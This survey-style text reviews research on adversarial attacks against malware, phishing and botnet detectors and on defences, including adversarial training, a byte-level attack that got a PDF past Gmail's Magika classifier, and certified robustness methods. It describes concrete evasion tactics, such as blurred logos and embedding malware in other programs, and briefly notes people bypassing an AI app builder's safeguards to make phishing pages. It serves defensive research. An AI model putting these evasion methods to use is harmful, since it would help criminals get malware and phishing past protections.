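The text classifiers were small language models. PWWS and TextFooler both replace words with synonyms. TextFooler supplied the realistic training examples, and DeepWordBug, which corrupts letters (for example, turning "poorly" into "pKorly"), supplied the unrealistic ones. Training on misspellings gave about half the benefit of training on synonyms. Results on offensive tweets and news articles followed the same pattern.

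This part of the study compares edits that a careful reader would reject with edits that might pass. It doesn't compare feature space with problem space, because DeepWordBug edits text just as the other attacks do. A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. Whether this makes misspelling unrealistic depends on the attacker. A spammer, for example, needs a message to be readable but not well written.

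The detectors searched records of network traffic for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. FENCE changes the numbers that describe the traffic but keeps them consistent with one another. For example, if it increases the number of packets sent, it also increases the number of bytes. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, the standard method from image research, and none of the examples it produced respected these relationships. On Neris and two other botnet datasets, training on its examples still protected the detector completely, and it harmed performance on ordinary traffic less than training on FENCE did.

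That is the study's best result for the proxy, but FENCE is itself a feature-space attack with added constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered real botnet traffic, so the experiment shows only that ignoring the constraints during training did no harm, not how the detector would fare against somebody who rewrote the botnet's code.

The malware test used real files. AIMED applies up to ten changes to a Windows program and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 1,500 examples from each of four attacks. Only AIMED's own examples noticeably improved its accuracy under AIMED. Training on examples from gradient attacks barely changed it, from 76.25% to 76.83%. With examples from a search called MoEvA2, it was about the same with constraints (75.75%) as without them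 (75.35%).

All of MoEvA2's constrained examples satisfied the rules the researchers had written for valid files, so meeting the known constraints was not enough to make a vector useful for training. MoEvA2 changed little besides byte frequencies, which were easy to alter without breaking a rule. AIMED also changed many features that describe which system functions a program imports.

### Direction and distance

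To explain why the three tasks came out so differently, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the examples themselves. For each original input, they measured whether the unrealistic and realistic attacks had moved it in the same direction. If $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ are the two changes, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_u\|_2 \, \|\delta_r\|_2}$$

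which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. In the toy example, removing a call and adding four components are the changes (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), with a similarity of 0.

They also gave each attack an "aggressiveness" score, which is the distance the attack moved an input divided by the distance from that input to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. For text, they measured both distances at the language model's last layer.

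| Data | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Effect of unrealistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial protection |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial protection |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full protection |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full protection |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full protection |
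| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

Malware stands out on both measures. The feature-space examples moved in a different direction from AIMED's and covered only one fiftieth of the distance to the nearest harmless program (an aggressiveness of 0.02), while AIMED went 42 times that distance. The gradient attack worked within a small $L_2$ limit and had to use a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradient to follow. The experiment is strong evidence that a small norm ball is a bad stand-in for AIMED, but weaker evidence about feature-space attacks that can travel farther.

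The other rows fit the explanation less well. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the botnet attacks as similarly aggressive, but on two of the three datasets FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as the gradient attack did. On the film reviews, the two attacks' directions were almost as similar as on Neris and their distances were better matched, yet the proxy did much worse. For text, the researchers point to coverage instead. TextFooler's examples were more spread out, by 72% on one measure for positive film reviews, so training on misspellings left some regions uncovered that synonyms could reach. This is plausible, but it means direction and distance can't distinguish a partial success from a complete one.

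### The cost of realistic examples

Unrealistic examples are used as a proxy because realistic ones take longer to generate. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack for the same task. The lowest ratio was for synonym replacement and the highest was for AIMED, which needed 45.3 seconds per example where the gradient attack needed 0.002. Longer generation time doesn't indicate that examples are better for training, since MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example and gave no protection.

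A defender can avoid most of this work by simulating the attacker's operations instead of performing them. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) did this for a detector in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a report of what a program did while running, such as the files it opened and the commands it executed. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate program, which learned by trial which entries in the report to change and earned a reward when the detector classified the malware as harmless.

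The attacker could make only changes that were also possible by modifying the compiled program. It could add entries of any kind to the report and replace most kinds, but it couldn't remove entries or replace the system functions that the malware called. If it renamed a file in one part of the report, it had to use the new name everywhere else. After each round of attacks, the researchers retrained the detector on the altered reports, and they repeated this 15 times. They then trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on malware that neither the attacker nor the detector had seen.

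With up to 1,000 changes per report, this new attacker evaded the original detector 73.8% of the time. Gradient-based adversarial training lowered the evasion rate only to 72.2%, while training on feasible changes lowered it to 0%. When the attacker could make 2,000 changes, the rate after training on feasible changes was 1.6%. Both limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%.

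Editing the reports took 45 hours, whereas running every altered program for the necessary 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. An attacker must produce a working file, but a defender needs only the feature vector that such a file would have. A defender can therefore train realistically in feature space, provided the permitted changes are those an attacker could make, rather than any change within a norm ball.

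The simulation is only as good as the defender's knowledge of what each operation does to the features. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked by hand that a few modified programs behaved as predicted. Scano and colleagues found much worse predictions when they measured the side effects of the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. A defender who trained on that attack's estimates would be preparing for apps that nobody can build.

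Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a set of operations with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1 - p$. This nearly restates the definition of robustness. It would make the 0% a guarantee only if the trained attacker were the best possible one, which their experiments can't establish.

*Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware* (Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) saved effort in another way, by using universal perturbations, each a fixed set of changes that works on many inputs. For a business that sells evasion to malware authors, a set of changes that works on every customer's file is worth much more than one made for each file. Universal perturbations also help defenders, because a few of them reveal weaknesses that affect the whole detector.

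Researchers hardened a neural network that used the DREBIN features for Android apps. They then searched again for the most effective attack against the hardened network, using combinations of up to ten pieces of code transplanted from harmless apps.

| Training | Unaltered malware detected, at 1% false alarms | Attacked malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| Up to 20 feature changes, mixed with unaltered malware | 87.2% | 89.2% |
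| Up to 40 feature changes, mixed with unaltered malware | 87.7% | 66.6% |
| Up to 40 feature changes, attacked malware only | 34.7% | 3.6% |
| Code transplants, last three rounds of training | 87.1% | 19.7% |

The defence with the lowest evasion rate in the table is a feature-space one, but it achieves that rate by detecting less ordinary malware, missing nearly two thirds of it. Training on the attacker's actual operations let through less than a third as many attacks as the best feature-space defence that reduced ordinary detection by a similar amount.

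For Windows programs, where making real examples is slower, the researchers recorded how often the recipes changed each feature and then generated random training vectors with the same frequencies. Although this method ignores connections between features, a new search using four operations succeeded 0.1% of the time, down from 34.1%. The detector also caught less of the unaltered malware, 83.6% instead of 92.1%.

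### When realistic examples fail to help

A realistic attack can be a poor proxy for a different realistic attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used a testing framework they call Rubik to train more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, varying the data, features, type of model and training attack. They tested the detectors against two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy, a version of the transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid relies only on queries to it.

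A neural network using DREBIN features and trained on PK-Greedy gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained instead on JSMA, an unrealistic attack that changes a few influential features, it gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. For this model, a defender who didn't know which attack to expect would have done better training on the unrealistic examples.

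The result did not hold for RAMDA, a much smaller set of Android features, where neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid resisted both attacks well. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a more or less blind attack can cover much of a small feature space, while one that closely follows the detector's weaknesses keeps returning to the same parts of it.

The advantage of realistic examples was more consistent when it came to preserving accuracy on unaltered apps. On RAMDA features, a linear detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 71.3 to 51.8 after training on gradient attacks within one limit, but only to 70.9 after training on PK-Greedy. The neural networks' scores barely fell in either case, presumably because the networks could bend their decision boundary around the attacked examples instead of shifting all of it.

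*REPLICANT* compares two realistic attacks that draw on the same code transplants and differ only in how they choose among them. APG, which also derives from the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, greedily picks the transplant that helps most. The other attacker uses reinforcement learning. After training on the reinforcement-learning attacker, seven kinds of detector let through 9.9% of its attacks on average and 16.3% of APG's. After training on APG, they let through 35.6% of APG's attacks and 62.4% of the reinforcement-learning attacker's.

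*REPLICANT* attributes the difference to the variety of attacks used in training. APG makes the same choices every time, whereas a learning attacker tries many combinations before it settles on good ones, and the detector trains on all those that succeeded. A lack of variety may also explain why training on EvadeML's attacks protected the PDF detectors so narrowly, although Tong and colleagues did not test that.

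### Judging a proxy in advance

A defender can check a proxy on a small scale before relying on it, by running real attack tools on some malware and recording which features change. The overlap between those features and the ones the training attack changes is probably the most useful thing to measure. Bostani and colleagues found that detectors resisted an attack better when their training examples had altered the features it relied on, even if those examples were unrealistic. The botnet result fits this, since FENCE and the gradient attack both made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic.

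The smoothness of the decision boundary, which some researchers treat as a sign of robustness, was a much worse predictor. One group of decision trees had nearly equal smoothness at two training settings, but their accuracy under PK-Greedy was 58.1% at one and 18.8% at the other.

Even a training attack that changes the same features as real attacks can be inadequate if its changes are too small. A limit borrowed from image research may be far too small for an attacker who can add any amount of code, so the limit should also be based on the recorded changes. Features that never change in any working sample could be held fixed. Recording several attacks also helps, since a training attack that closely matches one may match another poorly.

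A pilot run of the training takes little compute, but researchers disagree about how to interpret disappointing results. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise giving up on unrealistic examples that don't help in small numbers. In their tests on text and malware, quadrupling the number of examples made no difference. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks often did become more robust when unrealistic examples made up a larger share of the training malware. Both can be right, because more examples can help only if the changes they show are relevant to real attacks and the model is flexible enough to learn from them.

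These checks can only cover operations that the defender knows about. To test what happens when attackers acquire new ones, *REPLICANT* withheld half of the code transplants during training. The hardened detectors let through 8.7% of the learning attacker's attempts when it was limited to the transplants used in training, and 91.3% when it had the full set.

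## What attackers of deployed detectors do

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attackers were researchers. Their attacks show what is possible, but a defender deciding which operations to prepare for also needs to know what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that anybody had used adversarial examples against a deployed system. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

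This is weak evidence by itself, because a failure gets into such a database only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and makes it public.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The researchers also obtained data from a security company that runs a commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to get visitors to type in their passwords or card numbers. The detector uses several image classifiers to judge what a page looks like and produces a confidence score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and passes the uncertain ones to human analysts.

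In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, it gave uncertain results on 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers inspected 4,600 of these by eye before they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The other pages they inspected differed too much from the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

| Tactic | Pages (out of 100) |
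|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or grids of images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in images. None of them requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model beyond a guess that it uses logos and names. The changes they make also fall far outside the norm balls used in image research.

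However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had optimised a page until the detector was confident it was harmless, no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly worked, but much weaker evidence about the most successful ones. Even for the 100 pages, Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker had used gradients to choose the changes, and they note that they could be certain only by asking the attacker.

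### What contestants did

Evasion competitions leave a better record because the organisers log what people submit. In a 2021 contest, participants received ten phishing pages and had to alter each page's code, without changing how the page looked, until all seven detectors rated it less than 10% likely to be phishing. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent.

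| Final place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. The third-place entrant, a single person, used about twice as many but had finished a month earlier. The two winners, from the security company Kaspersky, first considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries. They wrote that they changed their minds when they saw how few queries the leader had used, and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth team probably automated its search, which used many queries but perhaps little labour.

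So the scoring rule discouraged automated search, which a criminal with cheap queries and expensive staff might prefer. But the contest detectors returned an exact score for every query, while a phisher facing the commercial detector would have to subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether it blocked the page.

The same competition series had a malware contest in 2020, with separate rounds for defenders and attackers. Detectors had to catch at least 90% of malware and flag at most 1% of harmless files. The winning detector included a layer designed to resist attackers who adapt by querying it, and it stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by embedding the malware in another program, a very large change to the file that took no sophisticated optimisation.

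### Whether people believe the evasive pages

Researchers disagree about whether a modified malicious app has to look plausible to a human analyst. The need for plausibility is clearer in phishing, because the attack works only if it deceives a person. A phishing page with no logo may get past the detector but fail to convince anybody.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested this with 126 participants who did not know the study was about phishing. They saw 18 real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and two legitimate pages. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People with IT expertise trusted the early pages about as much as everyone else did.

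Those averages depend on which pages the researchers chose. Most of the pages from the security company were crude, but the researchers deliberately included some convincing ones. They also showed the convincing pages first to avoid arousing suspicion, so we can't tell how much of the later drop in ratings came from cruder pages and how much from growing doubt. The question was also lenient, since a person might agree that a page shows a popular brand without being willing to type in a password.

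Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran a stricter test. They told 470 people in the United States that the task was to spot phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Yuan, Hao and colleagues made the rest by altering phishing pages until the pages got past their own detector.

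| Phishing pages | How often people recognised them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory pages with a new background image | 50% |
| Laboratory pages with a row of small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory pages that show the password as the user types it | 56% |
| Laboratory pages with spelling mistakes | 85% |

Real evasive pages were somewhat less convincing than ordinary phishing, although the two sets also differed in age and origin. They still fooled people 37% of the time, even when those people were looking for phishing. That is a good result for a phisher whose ordinary pages the detector would block.

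As with images, the size of a change poorly predicted whether people noticed it. A new background alters far more of the page than a few misspelled words do, yet it made people no more suspicious. Only three of the 89 explanations people gave for their answers about pages with a new background mentioned the background. People recognized most of the pages with misspellings as phishing, so plausibility does limit what phishers can do.

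### A gradient attack on Gmail

Gradient attacks can also work against deployed systems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the part of Gmail that scans attachments for malware. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type. One of the programs that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs.

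Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version with the same parameters, so the researchers could compute its gradients exactly. They adapted a search method first developed for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the classification, tries replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. When the search could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files.

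Many of those files would no longer have opened. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on seven common file types, changing only bytes that the format leaves free. This constraint raised the number of changes needed for 90% success to 13, and with more changes the attack succeeded every time. Moving from feature space to problem space made the attack only slightly harder here because most file formats have plenty of room for comments and other unused data.

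The 90% is the success rate against Magika, not against Gmail as a whole. To test Gmail itself, the researchers used a single malicious PDF that popular antivirus products already missed. They also had to get it past older file-type checks and remove its file extension, because Gmail uses extensions for routing as well. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled. A recipient's computer might not be able to open a file without an extension, though this one opened normally on a version of Linux. The researchers had Gmail's permission, and the attack no longer works.

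Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes so that they can compare defences, but they warn that the count doesn't measure the burden on an attacker. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous if it still runs. This matters for adversarial training, which they used to make versions of Magika meant to withstand up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes (an $L_0$ ball). Each version resisted changes up to its limit, but attacks that went beyond it soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with a limit of 10, and to below 90% with a limit of 15.

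### A defence with a secret key

Gmail could also stop using the published parameters. Nasr and colleagues found that retraining the same network from a different random start cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack to 35%. But attackers can train their own networks and look for changes that fool all of them, and such changes usually fool the hidden network too. Altering the network's design or the part of the file it reads made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

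The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the network. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The network learns to classify scrambled files, but an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input. In a test against an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

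Relying on a secret key is consistent with the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military cryptography in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because the attacker here may know everything except the key. Unlike in cryptography, however, nobody has shown that an attacker needs the key. Changing a large number of bytes at random can still fool the network, and an attacker who can send enough queries to the real system doesn't need a substitute model. The defence makes a particular kind of attack much harder, but it doesn't provide a certificate of robustness.

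A reviewer of the work by Apruzzese and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on the attacker not knowing what the defence is. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defences which withstand a fully informed attacker are better. They objected only to dismissing every defence that assumes a less informed attacker, since such attackers are probably more common.

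### The case for worrying about other things first

Facebook's defences against spam illustrate why many practitioners give adversarial examples a low priority. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for signs of automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time.
2. The second checks whether whoever is posting obtained access legitimately, for example through a real account.
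3. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting unusually fast.
4. Only the fourth examines the content, and this is where the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack do most of their work.

A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post at different times, so repeated queries are risky and hard to learn from. A gradient attack on the content classifier would not help the spammer get past the other three layers.

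In a public exchange in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale marks in common, not optimising an adversarial example. He predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, whose early work on PDF malware helped to found the field, replied that such attacks still reveal blind spots and that fixing these raises the attacker's costs. But he agreed that $L_p$ norms are not very useful for this purpose, and preferred to search over changes that the file format allows.

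*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detectors. It argues that real attackers lack access to a deployed model's gradients and can't easily query it, so most defences against gradient attacks require a lot of resources for little benefit. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

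Research has not matched these priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63% ran their experiments on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% tested a real system.

### What the lack of evidence implies

Defenders still have reason to prepare for gradient attacks, because criminals choose whichever method pays best against current defences, and the attacks on record partly reflect those defences. In an invented example, a phishing page is worth $100 if it gets past the detector. Blurring a logo costs $10 and works 30% of the time, for an expected profit of $20. An automated search costs $50 and works 65% of the time, for an expected profit of $15. Phishers therefore blur logos, and nobody observes a search. If the defender then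 halves the success rate of blurring, its expected profit drops to $5 and phishers do better by switching to the search, which a defender who had studied only recorded attacks would not be ready for.

The assumption that attackers can't get the gradients can also fail. Gmail's attackers could download the model. After Google changed that, attackers could still have beaten several of the simpler defences by training substitute models. Multiple layers of defence may also protect less than their number suggests. In Gmail, a mistake by Magika could keep a file from the scanner most likely to catch it. The other layers still made the attack harder, because the researchers had to choose the PDF carefully and give up its extension.

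Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies and researchers often have different attackers in mind. A spammer earns very little per message and so has to send a great many, which gives the defender many chances to notice a pattern. Facebook can tolerate missing the occasional spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user, but a hospital can't tolerate missing a single ransomware attack. It is reasonable to plan for typical attacks when each success does little harm. A defender who could suffer serious damage from one success has more reason to plan for the worst an attacker could do with real objects.

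### Attackers with AI tools

The economic argument depends on the price of skilled labour, which AI is reducing. Jia, writing for the security company ReliaQuest, reports that attackers mostly add AI to methods they already use, to save time and make the results more convincing. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1016*, people reportedly got around the safeguards of Lovable, an AI service for building web apps, and used it to create and host phishing pages that included evasion techniques. AI helps to produce attacks in both accounts, but neither describes criminals using it to search for changes that a particular detector misses.

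Such a search doesn't need gradients. In *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo attack phishing detectors with algorithms that try changes to a page and continue from the most promising ones. Real attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still search systematically.

Easier programming would weaken Berlin's argument in particular, because that argument rests on the effort needed to build a tool that produces varied attacks. AI can also remove some of the flaws that now warn victims. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, people spotted spelling mistakes far more easily than any other change, and Jia found attackers using AI to polish the text on their phishing pages.

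## Guarantees stated over the attacker's operations

Certificates are more valuable when attackers can easily automate their search for weaknesses, because they will find some that the defender's tests missed. But a certificate rules out every attack only if the set of inputs it covers contains everything the attacker can build, which is the containment test. Norm balls rarely pass this test for files, so several research groups have instead defined the set by operations, such as inserting bytes or adding pages to a PDF.

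A certificate meant for a realistic attack can still use a norm ball. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) sought guarantees against metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's code without changing what it does. Their detector uses the 2,381 features of EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows programs. It makes 50 altered copies of a program's feature vector and takes a vote. In each copy, it sets about a fifth of the features to zero and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the rest.

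The resulting certificate is an $L_2$ ball, with a radius of about 0.23 in the paper's example, so changing a count feature by 1 already falls outside it. The proof also has a gap, because Giri and colleagues use the radius formula for Gaussian smoothing, which assumes noise on every feature, but about 72% of their copies leave any given feature unchanged. Even a tiny change to that feature could therefore alter most of the votes. The engine they tested posed little threat, since the undefended detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one caught 99.86%.

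### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Inserting a byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison may find differences almost everywhere, even though the edit distance is 1.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to such edits by deleting bytes at random. The detector makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability $p$. It then runs an ordinary classifier on what remains of each copy and returns the most common result.

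The proof is simplest for an attacker who inserts $n$ bytes. Let $\mu$ be the share of the original file's copies that look malicious. With probability $p^n$, the random deletion removes all the inserted bytes from a copy of the modified file. That copy then has the same distribution as a copy of the original, so it looks malicious with probability $\mu$. Even if all the other copies look harmless, the share of the modified file's copies that look malicious is at least $p^n\mu$.

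When an attacker substitutes $n$ positions, a share $p^n$ of the copies have lost all of them, so the attack makes no difference to those copies. Even if it flips every malicious vote among the other copies, it lowers the malicious share $\mu$ by at most $1 - p^n$, leaving at least $\mu - (1 - p^n)$.

To handle mixtures of edits, Huang and colleagues use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of bytes that appears in the same order in both files. If the original has length $|x|$, the altered file $|x'|$, and the common subsequence $\ell$, the malicious share after the attack is at least

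$$p^{|x'|-|x|}\left(\mu - 1 + p^{|x|-\ell}\right)$$

The leading factor arises because reducing the altered file to a given sequence takes $|x'|-|x|$ more deletions than reducing the original to the same sequence. With insertions only, $\ell = |x|$ and the bound is again $p^n\mu$. For a fixed number of edits $r$, the bound is lowest when all are substitutions, so the file keeps its label if $\mu - 1 + p^r$ is at least one half.

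With a deletion rate of $p = 0.995$ and a unanimous vote, 128 edits leave at least $0.995^{128} \approx 53\%$ of the votes. The bound drops below one half at 139 edits, so majority vote at this rate can't certify more than 138 bytes.

At that rate, the detector was correct and certified at 128 bytes for 91% of test files from the Sleipnir2 dataset. Each certificate holds with 95% probability, because the detector estimates $\mu$ from a sample of 4,000 copies. Ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same neural network without smoothing. Results were worse on a larger dataset, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes produced a median radius of 68 bytes but cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

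As with Gaussian smoothing, requiring fewer votes to flag a file gives larger radii for malware. When 5% of the votes were enough, the median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones. This trade is good because few attackers want a detector to flag harmless software. The researchers adjusted the underlying classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware hardly changed.

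### Why larger insertions fall outside

Huang and colleagues examined a set of rules for YARA, a tool that scans files for known patterns, to show that 128 bytes matters. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so editing those bytes would probably evade it. Most published attacks on learned detectors make much larger changes. The success rates below are for Sleipnir2, with RS-Del deleting 97% of the bytes.

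| Attack | What it does | Median edit distance | Success, undefended | Success, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Changes header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| HDOS | Changes unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Disp (white-box) | Moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack | Overwrites unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| GAMMA | Adds sections from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

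A 128-byte certificate covers more than $10^{606}$ files around a 10-kilobyte program, but almost none of the files that the successful attacks produced. The only attacks that typically fit within 128 bytes rarely worked on the undefended detector.

Deleting more bytes can't close a gap this large. For $p^n$ to stay above one half, each copy can keep at most about $0.69/n$ of its bytes. If the certificate had to cover 17.2 KB of insertions, a copy of a one-megabyte program could keep about 40 bytes, too few for a classifier to judge the program. If it had to cover 2.1 MB, the copy could keep a third of a byte on average.

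### Voting by chunk

RS-Del has to allow for edits scattered anywhere in the file, but many of the larger attacks put their bytes in a few contiguous blocks. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. They split a file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. The split is fixed, so the certificate doesn't depend on random samples and holds with certainty.

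If an attacker overwrites a continuous block of $b$ bytes and each chunk has $z$ bytes, the block touches at most

$$\Delta = \lceil b/z \rceil + 1$$

chunks. At worst, each of these switches its vote from malicious to harmless, which reduces the margin by two. The detector therefore still flags the file if the malicious votes originally outnumber the harmless ones by at least $2\Delta$. Inserting a block only adds new votes, so a margin of $\Delta$ is enough. To keep an insertion from shifting the chunks after it, the detector first pads the header and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks.

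If 180 of a file's 200 chunks (102,400 bytes in total) vote malicious and 20 vote harmless, the margin is 160, and the certificate covers any overwritten block of up to 40,448 bytes or any inserted block of up to 81,408 bytes. RS-Del's certificate covers at most a few hundred bytes.

The table gives certified accuracy for a network using 512-byte chunks.

| Block size, as a share of the file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
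|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

This network's ordinary accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.1% instead of 97.0%. Another architecture lost only about two points on the test set, but its accuracy on the validation set fell from 98.4% to 86.9%.

Gibert and colleagues also combined several attacks into one. The undefended network detected 33.0% of the resulting files, RS-Del 66.0% and the chunk detector 85.2%. But they describe RS-Del as using a deletion probability of 3%, while Huang and colleagues deleted 97% of bytes in their own attack tests. If Gibert and colleagues did use 3%, the comparison is unfair to RS-Del, which can't certify even one inserted byte at that setting.

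Each certificate covers attacks that the other misses. In the 200-chunk example, changing one byte in each of 81 malicious-looking chunks could in principle flip the verdict, whereas RS-Del can cover 138 scattered changes. The chunk detector does far better against large insertions, but an attacker can still outvote it by doubling the file's size with harmless-looking content. GAMMA typically added 2.1 MB in the experiments on RS-Del, whereas Gibert and colleagues tested programs of at most 1 MB.

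### Adding and removing parts of a PDF

Bytes are a poor unit for measuring changes to documents, because a single paste can add hundreds of pages. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the tree formed by a PDF's objects, and measures the distance between two files as the number of subtrees directly below the root that differ. The detector has 3,514 features, each recording whether one of the structural paths used by Hidost is present. Inserting any number of pages changes one subtree, but can switch on up to 1,195 of these features.

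To verify a file, the researchers replace each feature the attacker may change with the interval from 0 to 1, then carry these intervals through the neural network layer by layer. The result is a range containing every score the attacker could reach. If the whole range is on the malicious side, the file is certified. The intervals also cover PDFs whose exploit no longer works, since running every variant to check would take too long.

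Training for these properties adds the worst-case loss over the set to the ordinary loss. The table shows the share of malicious test files with a certificate for each kind of change. All the models had at least 99% ordinary accuracy.

| Model | False alarms | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
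| Adversarial training, one branch | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
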